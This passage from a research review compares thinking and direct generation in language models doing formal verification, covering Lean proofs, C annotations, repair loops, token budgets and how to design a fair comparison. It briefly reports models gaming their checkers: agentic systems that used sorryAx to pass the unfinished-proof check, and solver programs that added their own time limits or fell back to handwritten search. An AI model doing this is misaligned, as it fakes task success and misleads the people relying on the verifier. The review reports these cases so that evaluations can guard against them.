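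*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) reports a case of narrowing. The reinforcement-trained version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 42 of the 244 miniF2F problems with 32 attempts per problem, and no more with 64. Burton supplied 15 tactic skeletons, which are partial proofs that steer the model toward different tactics. With 16 attempts per problem, the skeletons increased the number of problems solved by 45%, or about 12 on average. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and adding irrelevant comments made results worse, so the gain apparently came from varying the proofs and not just the prompts.

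However, Burton's prover solved only 42 problems, or 17% of miniF2F, while Xin and colleagues had measured about 51% for the same prover with 128 attempts. If Burton's prover had really stopped improving at 32 attempts, the extra attempts can't explain much of that difference. Something in Burton's setup probably held the prover back and may have partly caused the plateau. Burton's base model proved nothing, so it couldn't overtake the trained one as base models did in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

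The effect was also weaker in newer provers. The skeletons let DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solve three problems it never solved without them, but its total barely changed. Goedel-Prover, which was trained by imitating proofs rather than by reinforcement learning, solved 10 fewer problems with the skeletons. Burton's experiments compare prompts and training methods, so they don't show whether a reasoning trace makes a prover's attempts more or less varied.

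Ma and colleagues measured how varied a model's answers were in the two modes, but only for mathematics problems with a definite answer. They calculated the entropy of the model's answers to each question, then averaged it over each benchmark. Entropy is zero if every attempt gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Thinking | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
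| AIME 2025 | 1,800 | 3.66 | 3.76 |
| | 3,500 | 3.03 | 3.43 |
| AMC 2023 | 700 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| | 1,700 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| OlympiadBench | 800 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| | 1,900 | 1.16 | 1.42 |

Neither mode was consistently more varied. AIME and AMC were the only benchmarks where entropy varied less from question to question with direct generation. Ma and colleagues suggest that this evenness might help over many attempts, but on OlympiadBench the spread was almost the same in both modes.

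Entropy is also a poor measure of useful variety, because it counts wrong answers. A model that always answers correctly has zero entropy, while one that guesses wildly has high entropy. On AMC with 700 tokens, thinking had higher entropy and a much lower score, probably because the model often had to answer before it had finished reasoning. Entropy also doesn't transfer directly to Lean, since two proofs can differ in every line and still use the same idea.

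For formal output, the range of attempts is better measured by how many additional problems a model solves when it gets more attempts. The best comparisons contradict the idea that thinking narrows this range. With more attempts, thinking's lead over direct generation grew for DeepSeek's 671B prover on miniF2F and for all five models on the older C programs. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3.1, whose two modes were 6 points apart on those C programs with one attempt and 37 points apart with 32.

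The two modes had similar success rates on a single attempt, so those rates can't explain most of that gap. With direct generation, the model's successes were concentrated on about half of the programs, while with thinking they were spread over nearly all of them. Longer traces may even have caused the wider spread. A model that samples thousands of tokens before it writes an annotation has many chances to arrive at a different approach, whereas short direct answers to the same prompt may often be nearly the same.

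## Does thinking still help when the checker's errors are fed back?

Thinking can still help when the model sees the checker's error messages, but how much depends on the rest of the pipeline. On C programs, thinking added about 2 points to a pipeline that split each program into small annotation tasks, and 18 points to a version that kept only the verifier's feedback. Few experiments in this setting have run the same model with thinking on and off. Most use a fixed amount of thinking and compare revising a failed attempt with starting again.

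### From an error message to a revised proof

Nearly all the results so far come from separate attempts, in which the model never learns why an earlier one failed. A repair loop works differently:

1. The model writes a proof, an annotated program or a solver program.
2. The checker tests it.
3. If the checker rejects it, a script returns the failed output and the error messages to the model.
4. The model writes a revised version, and the loop continues until the checker accepts one or the budget runs out.

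*Compile to Compress* gives an example in which the prover must show that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20 for every natural number n. The prover first tried to show by induction on the exponent that 4^(n+1) always leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. Lean reported that the zero case came down to proving "False", because the induction started from an exponent of 0, and 4^0 = 1 leaves a remainder of 1.

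The prover then went through the messages in its trace, dropped the first approach and settled on induction on n for the whole expression. For n = 0 the expression is 24, which is divisible by 12. Each later case follows from the one before, because 4^(n+2) + 20 = 4(4^(n+1) + 20) − 60. Lean accepted this proof.

The model used Lean's error message to locate the failure and its reasoning trace to find another approach. In a single attempt, it has to do both in the trace. If a model uses its trace mostly to look for mistakes, error messages could replace much of it and be more reliable. Thinking should still help when errors are fed back if the model uses it mostly to plan.

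### AutoSpec on C programs

The best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran Qwen3-32B with and without thinking inside AutoSpec, an existing pipeline for annotating C programs. AutoSpec finds the places in a program that need annotations, asks the model to fill them one at a time in order of execution, and uses the verifier to filter out invalid annotations. The table shows the percentage of programs solved in one run and the average number of tokens used.

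| Setup | Older programs | Tokens | Newer programs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no pipeline | 6.3 | 208 | 0.3 | 169 |
| Thinking, no pipeline | 27.4 | 2,045 | 7.4 | 3,837 |
| Direct, in AutoSpec | 49.7 | 2,001 | 15.6 | 1,864 |
| Thinking, in AutoSpec | 51.9 | 3,857 | 16.5 | 5,040 |

On the older programs, the pipeline without thinking solved far more than thinking without the pipeline, using about the same number of tokens. It was probably cheaper too, since most of the tokens AutoSpec adds are input, which usually costs less than output. Adding thinking to the pipeline nearly doubled the tokens and gained about 2 points.

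It would be easy to conclude that error messages make thinking redundant, but AutoSpec does more than return errors. Its prompts contain worked examples, which the direct prompts lacked. It also asks for annotations at given places instead of a whole file, so the model has less opportunity to alter the program. To separate some of these effects, Xu and colleagues ran the program analysis and the verifier feedback on their own. The next table gives Qwen3-32B's results, with direct generation first and thinking second. (The figures for the full pipeline differ slightly from those above, as they do in the paper.)

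| Version | Older, one run | Older, five runs | Newer, one run | Newer, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoSpec | 49.6 → 51.6 | 58.2 → 64.4 | 15.6 → 16.5 | 22.2 → 23.9 |
| Program analysis only | 32.2 → 33.5 | 44.4 → 51.9 | 9.8 → 8.7 | 15.6 → 17.2 |
| Verifier feedback only | 36.6 → 55.1 | 60.2 → 80.9 | 29.8 → 31.1 | 50.4 → 69.6 |

With verifier feedback only, thinking added 18 points on the older programs in a single run, but on the newer programs thinking and direct generation were almost level. Over five runs, thinking added about 20 points on both groups, so its successes on the newer ones must have been spread across more programs.

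Program analysis, not feedback, therefore seems to remove most of the benefit of thinking. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a program into parts makes the model overlook how the parts are connected. In one failure they report with thinking on, an inner loop filled an array two entries at a time. The outer loop needed an invariant summarizing what the inner loop had done so far, and the model left it out. A model that sees only one small task at a time has less to reason about, and thinking can't supply the context missing from its input.

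DeepSeek-R1, which always thinks before answering, fits this explanation. On the newer programs, its five-attempt score fell by about a third, from 31.8% with a plain prompt to 21.1% in AutoSpec. Xu and colleagues describe the drop as as much as 50% because they calculate it relative to the lower score. With verifier feedback alone, R1 solved 75.2%, so their conclusion that reasoning and agent workflows are hard to combine applies to the full pipeline but not to the feedback.

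Five rounds of repair in AutoSpec did better than five fresh runs for every model. On the newer programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 25.8% to 57.5%, and Qwen3-32B went from 22.2% to 31.7% without thinking and from 23.9% to 34.4% with it. After five rounds, thinking was ahead by less than a percentage point on the older programs and by about 3 points on the newer ones.

The feedback-only results show that the gains from thinking and feedback can add up, though only Qwen3-32B ran in both modes. They don't show whether the combined gain justifies the extra tokens, because Xu and colleagues give token counts for the full pipeline but not for the reduced versions or the five rounds. The Dafny experiment by Breen and colleagues also suggests that the gains can add up, since extra reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 more when the model could correct its errors than in a single attempt.

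### Revising or starting again in Lean

The main experiments on repair in Lean don't compare extended reasoning with direct generation. But they show when an error message helps more than another independent attempt, which affects how much extended reasoning could add.

*Compile to Compress* trained Goedel-Prover-V2-32B to revise failed proofs. At each step, a search procedure randomly picks either the original problem to attempt afresh or an earlier failed proof to revise. On average, about five of every 64 attempts at a problem are fresh. The table compares this method with the original prover making only fresh attempts. The first three rows allow 64 attempts per problem and the last allows 256. Token counts are totals in millions.

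| Benchmark | Solved, fresh → revising | Output tokens | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 84.4% → 84.4% | 8.2 → 9.8 | 0.8 → 8.3 |
| ProofNet | 15.6% → 23.7% | 123 → 54 | 3.3 → 54 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 14.7% → 30.3% | 143 → 73 | 4.3 → 41 |
| PutnamBench | 41 → 104 problems | 925 → 476 | 54 → 510 |

Revision roughly halved output tokens on the three harder benchmarks, but input tokens grew about tenfold or more because each revision takes the failed proof and its errors as input. On PutnamBench, total tokens hardly changed (979 million and 986 million), so the saving depends on input tokens being cheaper than output tokens.

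Some of the gain came from training. With 64 attempts, the original prover solved 32 PutnamBench problems by starting over each time and 46 when it could also revise. After training, it solved 63.

Average output per attempt on PutnamBench fell from about 10,100 tokens to 3,600. *Compile to Compress* attributes the drop to the failed proof, which preserves earlier progress and reduces the need for long exploration. If so, feedback replaces part of the trace. But the prover had also learned from explanations that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for the revisions, and it may just have learned to write more briefly. The prover wrote a plan before the proof in both conditions, so the experiment can't show what would happen without one.

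*Compile to Compress* also derives that, for a given number of attempts, revising beats starting again only if a revision is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. That explains the lack of improvement on miniF2F, where fresh attempts already solve most problems.

In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) measured the cost in dollars. They collected unfinished proofs from 78 Lean projects and tested models on 1,000 of them. Each model either made 32 separate attempts or revised its answer up to 16 times using Lean's messages. An agentic version of the revision loop could also search Lean's library.

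| Model | Strategy | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 32 separate attempts | 20.5% | $1,989 |
| | Self-correcting | 27.9% | $792 |
| | Agentic | 30.3% | $967 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 separate attempts | 15.4% | $1,101 |
| | Self-correcting | 27.1% | $1,891 |

For Gemini, the feedback loop solved more tasks than separate attempts did and cost less than half as much. For Claude, the loop cost 72% more, but the extra money would have bought only about 23 more separate attempts per task. Those would probably not have closed the 12-point gap, since going from 1 attempt to 32 had raised Claude's score by less than 8 points.

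Letson and colleagues say that being able to compile a solution helps much more than a longer reasoning budget, but they didn't test different budgets. Their token totals suggest that the amount of reasoning still varied. If every task got all 32 separate attempts, Claude wrote about 530 tokens per attempt, little more than a bare proof. When errors were fed back, it wrote at least 3,300 per attempt, so some of its improvement may come from writing more, not only from the error messages. Gemini's result is better evidence that feedback itself helps, because it wrote about 20,000 tokens per separate attempt and at least 15,000 per attempt with feedback.

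Repairing a program using the checker's errors doesn't always work better than making separate attempts. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified programs for classical algorithms, gave GPT-OSS-120B the same total generation budget for each. Repair was not significantly better in Dafny, Verus or Lean, and 15 rounds of it often did worse.

A poor starting draft may be one reason that revising a proof sometimes helps less than starting again. In *Prover Agent*, Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a prover draft proofs from scratch, then repeatedly revise the draft with the fewest Lean errors. With only 1 or 10 drafts to choose from, even 100 revisions left the prover well behind one that kept starting again. With 50 drafts, another 50 revisions raised Goedel-Prover-V2-8B from 84.4% to 85.7% on miniF2F and DeepSeek's 7B prover from 79.9% to 82.0%. These gains amount to about three and five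 problems, but fresh attempts alone had stopped helping after about 80.

### Which errors a message can fix

Error messages are most useful for mistakes in a particular line. *MathAdv* (2026) returned Lean's messages for up to three turns while holding the total number of attempts fixed, and both models it tested improved. Feedback worked best on syntax errors and on expressions that Lean could not interpret. After those errors were fixed, the remaining failures were often unproved goals or misapplied theorems. The messages did not reliably help the models fix a wrong or incomplete strategy.

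*Compile to Compress* measured how often revision removed each kind of error on problems that the original prover had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Among the common errors, revision most often removed Lean's failure to infer background structure that an expression needs, at 4% of the time. It removed unknown-name errors 1.4% of the time and unproved goals 0.3% of the time. When linarith, a tactic for linear arithmetic, couldn't derive a result, revision removed the error only 0.07% of the time. That error often means that the claim doesn't follow from the available facts, so changing the line won't help.

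Error messages only partly help with misused library theorems, because they can show that a name doesn't exist without giving the right one. A search tool sometimes helps. In one SorryDB task, the proof had to show that squaring the norm of a certain kind of random process preserves its continuity properties. With library search, Gemini relied on a lemma that doesn't exist. Without it, Gemini split the definition into its two parts and proved each one.

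Feeding errors back also gives a model repeated chances to find a weakness in the checking script. Letson and colleagues report that their agentic systems used sorryAx, the axiom behind Lean's "sorry" placeholder, to get past the check for unfinished proofs.

A translation can be wrong without causing an error message. In Ana and Ben's problem, a crash or a report that no solution exists would give the model a reason to revise its translation. But if the model ends Ana's busy period an hour too early, Z3 returns a meeting time and the loop stops. This is why returning error messages to the model in Amonkar and colleagues' experiments removed most crashes but didn't correct the wrong plans.

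### Choosing a plan and reading the problem

Thinking should therefore help most with errors that the checker's messages don't fix, such as a bad plan for a proof. In Prover Agent, a separate reasoning model first writes a proof in ordinary language, and the Lean prover uses it as a guide. With these plans, DeepSeek's 7B prover solved 79.9% of miniF2F in 50 attempts, before any revision. Without them, it needed 1,024 attempts to reach the same score. These counts exclude the computation used to write the plans. The prover was also already thinking in both cases, so the comparison measures the value of additional planning.

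The system can also propose and prove lemmas when revision stops helping. In one case it tried the special case n = 3, and the prover started its next trace from that case and quickly reached induction. Without the lemma, the prover also reached induction eventually but failed to work out the details. Baba and colleagues found that lemmas raised both provers' final scores by a further 0.8 points.

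*MechMath* (2026) removed the informal proof step from a system that breaks proofs into smaller pieces. The system then made more errors and failed to prove one of four Putnam problems, though four is a very small sample. *MechMath* also added a quick first attempt without an informal proof, since easy theorems may not need one.

Reasoning about a failure can help too. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems with a fixed thinking budget of 10,000 tokens. Returning Lean's errors produced the largest gain of any component, but a model that saw only its last attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. The model proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost when it reflected on each failure and kept short notes than when it saw its last five attempts in full.

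Sometimes the mathematics has to change before any Lean proof can work. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a problem in ordinary language, finds an answer, states it in Lean and tries to prove it. After each failure, a language model decides whether to repair the Lean code or redo the mathematics. In one problem, the first answer contained π^7 instead of π^6, so the system had to solve the problem again.

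This loop produced accepted proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem produced an accepted proof for one. On AIME 2026, the loop solved all 30 problems and independent attempts solved 29. The remaining problem failed because the initial answer was wrong, and new proofs could not correct that. Trying new answers might have solved the problem, so the comparison somewhat favors the loop.

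The other mistake that error messages don't reveal is a misreading of the problem. In the logic textbook project, Feng and colleagues found that agents that inherited a wrong definition tended to work around it instead of correcting it. The errors spread until experts had to undo everything that depended on the definition. In one case, Lean kept rejecting an agent's proofs of a later theorem, but the agent couldn't tell whether the theorem was hard to prove or the definition was wrong.

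A second reading of the problem can catch some of these mistakes. MAGENTA uses a language model to compare each Lean statement with the original problem before trying to prove the statement. On the 30 AIME 2026 problems, the system without this step returned 11 accepted proofs, 5 of which certified a wrong answer. With the step, it returned 19, all with correct answers.

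## How should a fair comparison be designed?

A fair design depends on whether researchers want to know which mode does better in a single attempt, which solves more problems on a given budget, or which makes the better complete system, with its prompts, repair loop and search tools. The answers can differ. For example, DeepSeek's 7B prover solves more of miniF2F with thinking when each mode gets one attempt, but more with direct generation when each gets about 4,000 tokens per problem.

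A single-attempt comparison gives both modes enough tokens to finish one attempt and ignores differences in tokens, time and money. Researchers should still sample several attempts per problem, because averaging them gives a steadier estimate of the success rate. A budget comparison fixes the tokens, time or money and lets each mode use them in its own way, so direct generation might make ten attempts while thinking makes one. A system comparison gives each mode the best pipeline that its developers can build with the same effort. The result helps users choose a system but doesn't show how much thinking contributed, because the pipelines may differ in other ways. A shared pipeline avoids those differences but may suit one mode better. For example, AutoSpec's program analysis removed most of the benefit of thinking on C programs.

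### Isolating the effect of thinking

The two modes should use the same weights. If they come from separate checkpoints, such as an instruct model and a thinking model, differences in training data can look like an effect of thinking. Hybrid models avoid most of this problem, though their developers may have trained one mode more intensively, as DeepSeek did with its prover. A comparison within a hybrid model therefore measures the two modes as trained. To isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, researchers would also have to train both modes equivalently.

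The direct mode should also answer without extended reasoning, but many instruct models still reason at length in their answers. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, argues that accuracy comparisons mislead unless they also report how many tokens each model wrote. Ma and colleagues had the same problem on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where prefilling the thinking block hardly shortened the output. LiveCodeBench was also the only benchmark where thinking won on a single attempt even with a small token budget.

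For formal output, a fair comparison needs separate token counts for the trace, any prose before the code, the comments and the code itself, because a long proof and a short proof with long comments can have the same total. A script can count these. Researchers could also run direct generation in two ways, once with comments allowed and once with the answer starting inside the code block and comments blocked. If the model does better with comments allowed, it is probably using them for some of the reasoning it would otherwise do in a trace.

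### Token limits

A token limit can decide the result if one mode reaches it more often. Feng and colleagues used two kinds of limit for their thinking models in the logic textbook study. For most models, the trace and the answer shared 32,768 tokens. For Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, the trace and the answer each had a separate limit of 16,384 tokens. With the shared limit, a trace of 32,000 tokens leaves 768 for the Lean file, which may be too few. With separate limits, the answer always has 16,384 tokens available, but the same trace would be cut off about halfway through. Either rule is acceptable, but using both in one study makes the models harder to compare.

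Experiments can also set different token limits for the two modes. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) gave its no-thinking baseline a limit of 10,000 tokens, after which the model had to state a final answer, and gave the other conditions a different limit.

A safer rule is to give both modes the same token limit for the answer and to set a separate limit for the reasoning trace. The answer limit could be twice the length of the longest reference solution. The trace limit should be high enough that very few traces reach it in a trial run. In a budget comparison, both trace and answer tokens still count toward the budget.

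For each mode, researchers should report what share of attempts the checker accepted, what share it rejected, and what share reached the limit before finishing. Feng and colleagues similarly separate attempts that produced no file in time from files that didn't compile. Truncated attempts should still count as failures in the main score. Long traces are more common on hard problems, so excluding truncated attempts would make extended reasoning look better than it is.

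Forcing a model to answer at the token limit can show why it failed. *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, tested small versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems. With up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer, one version solved 39.0% and another 27.8%. When both had to answer after 16,000 tokens, they solved 41.0% and 41.4%. The first version's 11-point lead had come from finishing more traces, not from solving problems the other couldn't.

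But a forced answer isn't what a user would normally get. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small reasoning models in auctions, forced models to write set numbers of reasoning tokens, from 0 to 768, then read off their most likely choice. It uses forcing as a way to measure models and treats the unforced run as the result that matters in deployment. Forcing is also harder with proofs, because a model can name an option with one letter but needs hundreds of tokens to write a proof.

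### Sampling settings

Using the same sampling settings for both modes may favor one of them. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 in both modes, following the recommendations for DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model. These settings control how often a model picks less probable tokens. Direct generation might have done better with other values, but that is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the ones they found. Conversely, greedy decoding can put thinking at a disadvantage, as it may have done in the Rust and logic experiments.

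It is better to tune each mode separately on problems outside the final test, and to try the same number of settings for each. The best temperature can depend on the number of attempts, since a low temperature often suits a single attempt, while a higher one can help over many attempts by making them more varied. Researchers who report both pass@1 and pass@32 should say which they tuned for.

### The checker and its limits

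Both modes need the same checker version, time limit and hardware. The version matters because of bugs like the one in Lean 4.9.0, which let the 7B prover's incomplete proofs pass. The time limit matters because one mode may write proofs that take longer to check, and a short limit would then reject some of its correct proofs.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, language models often wrote their own time limits into solver programs, which would have cut the search short. The prompt therefore banned these limits, and the test script enforced a single one from outside. Models also wrapped the solver call in code that switched to a handwritten Python search if the call failed. Wang and colleagues banned this too, because a program that no longer uses the solver can't show how well the model writes solver code.

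A fair comparison should include a measure of faithfulness as well as an acceptance rate. Wang and colleagues report how many programs returned a solution and how many of those solutions passed an independent verifier. Leang and colleagues, who built MAGENTA, define a false certification rate, the share of accepted proofs that certify a wrong answer. Either measure should be reported separately for thinking and direct generation. If thinking produces 50 accepted translations, 10 of them wrong, and direct generation produces 45, 2 of them wrong, thinking has the higher acceptance rate but fewer correct translations (40 versus 43).

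Tests of faithfulness also make mistakes. Feng and colleagues compared their test with BEq+, an existing method for deciding whether two Lean statements are equivalent. The two agreed on 90.9% of 19,072 comparisons, and counting an output as faithful if either test accepted it raised the average score by only 0.4 points. This is reassuring about the overall scores, but a fair comparison of modes also requires the test to reject correct answers equally often in both. Reviewers can check this by reading a sample of rejected outputs from each mode without knowing which mode produced them.

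### Problems the model may have seen, and how hard they are

Having seen a problem in training gives both modes of a hybrid model an advantage, but perhaps not an equal one. A model that remembers a proof can write it down without extended reasoning, so familiar problems could hide the value of that reasoning. The most direct remedy is to test on problems published after the model's training data ends.

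A fair comparison can also reword familiar problems to check for memorization. Leang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every AIME 2026 problem without changing its answer. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80% to 70%, while the full MAGENTA system built on it stayed at 100%. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient evidence against memorization, because a stronger test would change the numbers and so the answer. The test is also small, with only 30 problems, so the 10-point drop represents just three of them.

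A benchmark built with the help of language models could favor models from the same families. Feng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 to produce their reference translations, but found little sign of this bias. Claude and GPT models solved 101 of the 327 items, and models from other families also solved all but 7 of those.

The effect of thinking seems to change with difficulty, so researchers should sort problems by difficulty before the experiment, using something other than the results they want to compare. If they call a problem hard because direct generation failed on it, the hard group will include some problems on which direct generation was merely unlucky, and the results for that group will overstate the benefit of thinking. Xu and colleagues measured difficulty by features of the program, such as the number of lines, variable declarations and function calls. Wang and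 colleagues wrote generators that make increasingly large instances of the same problem. A third model's success rate would also work.

### Measuring results against a budget

A pass@k curve shows how much each mode gains from more attempts, but it treats a short attempt and a long one as equal. Researchers should therefore also plot the share of problems solved against the resources used. Leang and colleagues call this the cumulative pass rate and define it as

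Pass_u(β) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[Ver(q) = 1 and u(q) ≤ β],

where the sum runs over every problem q in the benchmark D. Ver(q) is 1 if the system ends with a verified proof of q, u(q) is the number of tokens it needed, and β is the budget. The bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise.

Suppose a system proves four of a benchmark's five problems, after 2,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 40,000 tokens. Its cumulative pass rate is 40% with a budget of 5,000 tokens per problem, 60% with 10,000 and 80% with 50,000. Plotting this rate against the budget for each mode shows where extended reasoning overtakes direct generation, if it does.

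The same formula works for dollars or seconds. Whatever the unit, u(q) should include failed attempts, the tokens in error messages and the time the checker takes. If the checker can accept wrong outputs, Ver(q) should be 1 only when the output is both accepted and correct. A single run gives a jagged curve that depends on the order of successful and failed attempts. If the attempts are independent, researchers can shuffle the stored results many times and average the curves.

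In Leang and colleagues' results, the ranking of two systems depends on what u(q) includes. They ran MAGENTA with two different provers, Leanstral, which has open weights, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol running in Codex. Both versions proved every AIME 2026 problem, but the Leanstral version needed about 60,000 tokens from the model that solves the problem in words, and the Codex version needed about 900,000. Leanstral also works through many steps inside each call. It had used about 300 steps by the time it had proved half the problems and up to 3,000 by the end. When Leang and colleagues counted these steps, Codex ranked ahead. That ranking is uncertain because Codex doesn't reveal how many steps it takes internally.

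Monetary cost is also hard to compare, since prices change and providers charge different rates for input and output tokens. If researchers publish both token counts, readers can work out the cost at current prices. Researchers should report latency as the actual waiting time, including solver checks, and state the hardware and the number of attempts run in parallel.

To measure the effect of more reasoning, a study should give the same model different reasoning budgets on the same items. Comparing the lengths of successful and failed attempts isn't enough, because hard items could cause both long traces and failures. Feng and colleagues found that thinking models wrote substantially more reasoning tokens when their translations were wrong, and they conclude that more computation alone won't solve the task. They would have to vary the budget to test that conclusion.

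### Comparing the modes problem by problem

Both modes should attempt the same problems, and the analysis should compare them on each one. Suppose thinking solves 70 of 100 problems and direct generation solves 65:

| | Direct solves it | Direct fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking solves it | 60 | 10 |
| Thinking fails | 5 | 25 |

The 60 problems that both modes solve and the 25 that neither solves can't show which mode is better. Only the other 15 can. If the modes were equally good, each of those 15 would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test asks how often 15 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 5:

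p = 2 · [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1) + … + C(15, 5)] / 2^15 = 2 · 4,944 / 32,768 ≈ 0.30.

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time, so the five-point gap here is weak evidence of a real difference. The same gap can give a different p-value depending on how many problems only one method solved. The p-value would be 0.06 if thinking alone solved five problems and direct generation alone solved none, but about 0.59 if those counts were 30 and 25. With the proportions in the table, researchers would need around 500 problems to have an 80% chance of a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

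McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per problem for each mode, such as whether the mode solved it within 10,000 tokens. If there are many attempts per problem, researchers can calculate the difference between the modes' success rates on each problem and average the differences. They can estimate the uncertainty in that average by repeatedly drawing problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating it. All attempts at a problem have to stay together when it is drawn, because 32 attempts at one problem give much less information about performance on a benchmark than single attempts at 32 problems.

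To see which features make a textbook item hard to translate, Feng and colleagues combined six runs on 325 items and treated the 1,950 results as independent. They acknowledge that this slightly exaggerates the statistical significance. As a useful check, they report that each run on its own gives roughly the same ranking of features.

A large p-value doesn't show that the two modes are equally good. A researcher who wants to claim that thinking adds nothing should say in advance how large a difference would matter, then report a confidence interval for the difference.

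### A complete protocol

An experiment that covered all of this would vary four things:

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Mode | Direct generation; thinking; direct generation first, then thinking on the failures |
| Task | Lean proofs; annotations for C programs; translations for a solver |
| Feedback | Separate attempts; a repair loop with the checker's messages |
| Budget | Every level up to 144,000 tokens per problem |

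The largest budget is about what DeepSeek's 7B prover uses for 32 attempts with thinking. Researchers don't need a separate run for each smaller budget, because they can read the results off the cumulative curve. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose at least three hybrid models from different developers.
2. Collect 500 problems for each task, including as many as possible from after the models' training data ends. Sort them by difficulty using another model's success rate.
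3. Set aside 50 more problems per task. Use them to tune the prompt and sampling settings for each mode, with equal effort, and to set the trace limit.
4. Before the main run, publish the main comparison for each task and the smallest difference that would matter. With this many conditions, some differences will look significant by chance.
5. Run both modes on every problem until they use up the budget. In the repair loop, show both modes the same messages and the same number of earlier attempts.
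6. Check every accepted proof again with a stricter tool, such as SafeVerify for Lean. Compare annotated programs with the originals, including any added assumptions. Run each translation on several sets of data and test the solutions with an independent verifier.
7. Publish every attempt with its mode, token counts, checking time and result.

With two modes, two kinds of feedback and 1,500 problems, this comparison would take at most about 860 million tokens per model. *Compile to Compress* used more than that in a single test on PutnamBench. Researchers can evaluate the mixed strategy by combining attempts they already have, without new runs, if each mode starts from the original problem.

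If the budget allowed, a third kind of feedback would be worth adding, in which the model receives its failed attempt and the checker's rejection, but no error message. Without this condition, the experiment couldn't show whether an improvement in the repair loop came from the error messages or just from having the earlier attempt in the prompt. Another useful control comes from Wang and colleagues, who keep both the first version of a program that runs and the final revised version, and test both on every instance. This shows whether revision improved the answers or only made the program run.

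### How four existing studies measure up

The table applies the main requirements to four of the studies that have shaped this debate:

| Requirement | Xu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | C annotations | Lean proofs, among others | Lean proofs | Optimization |
| Same weights in both modes | Yes, in four of five pairs | Yes | Yes, but trained differently | No |
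| Length of direct output reported | For one pair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truncated outputs counted separately | No | No | No | No |
| Several attempts per problem | 32 | Up to 64 | Up to 8,192 | 8, in their own runs |
| Protection against false acceptance | Good, but ignores added assumptions | Lean | Weakened by the Lean 4.9.0 bug | Weak, since only the best value counts |
| Protection against contamination | Older and newer programs | New problems for mathematics, not Lean | Test problems kept out of the prover's training | Test problems kept out of STORM's training |
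| Range of difficulty | Two groups that also differ in age | Several benchmarks | Several benchmarks | Five benchmarks, easy to hard |
| Results at equal token budgets | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of checking included | No | No | No | No |
| Paired test | No | No | No | No |

The missing paired tests matter less when the gap is large. With 32 attempts at each of the 270 older C programs, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 138 directly and 239 with thinking. Thinking failed on 31 programs, so direct generation solved at most 31 that thinking didn't. Even if it solved all 31, thinking solved 132 that direct generation didn't, and chance would almost never produce a split of 132 to 31.

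DeepSeek's larger prover is a closer case. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved about 180 of miniF2F's 244 problems directly and 201 with thinking. By the same reasoning, the worst case is that it solved 64 problems only with thinking and 43 only directly, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. With 8,192 attempts, the worst case is 53 to 27, and p falls to about 0.005. The true p-values are probably much smaller, since direct generation is unlikely to have solved every problem that thinking missed. They could be calculated without new runs from a list of the problems that each mode solved.

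Ma and colleagues found that the two modes did equally well on Lean proofs, but a confidence interval would be more useful than a p-value for interpreting that result. Direct generation led by 1.6 points on the first attempt at miniF2F. If the two modes had different outcomes on 30 of the 244 problems, the 95% interval would run from about 3 points in favor of thinking to 6 points in favor of direct generation. The data would then rule out a large benefit from thinking for that model, but not a small one.

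The main problem with Tang and colleagues' comparison is its design. Training Qwen3-4B on direct answers changed more than whether the model reasoned, and no statistical test can separate those effects. The NL4OPT test is also too small to provide strong statistical evidence. DeepSeek-V3's actual lead over R1 was less than three problems, and even if V3 had solved three problems that R1 missed and R1 had solved none that V3 missed, p would be 0.25.
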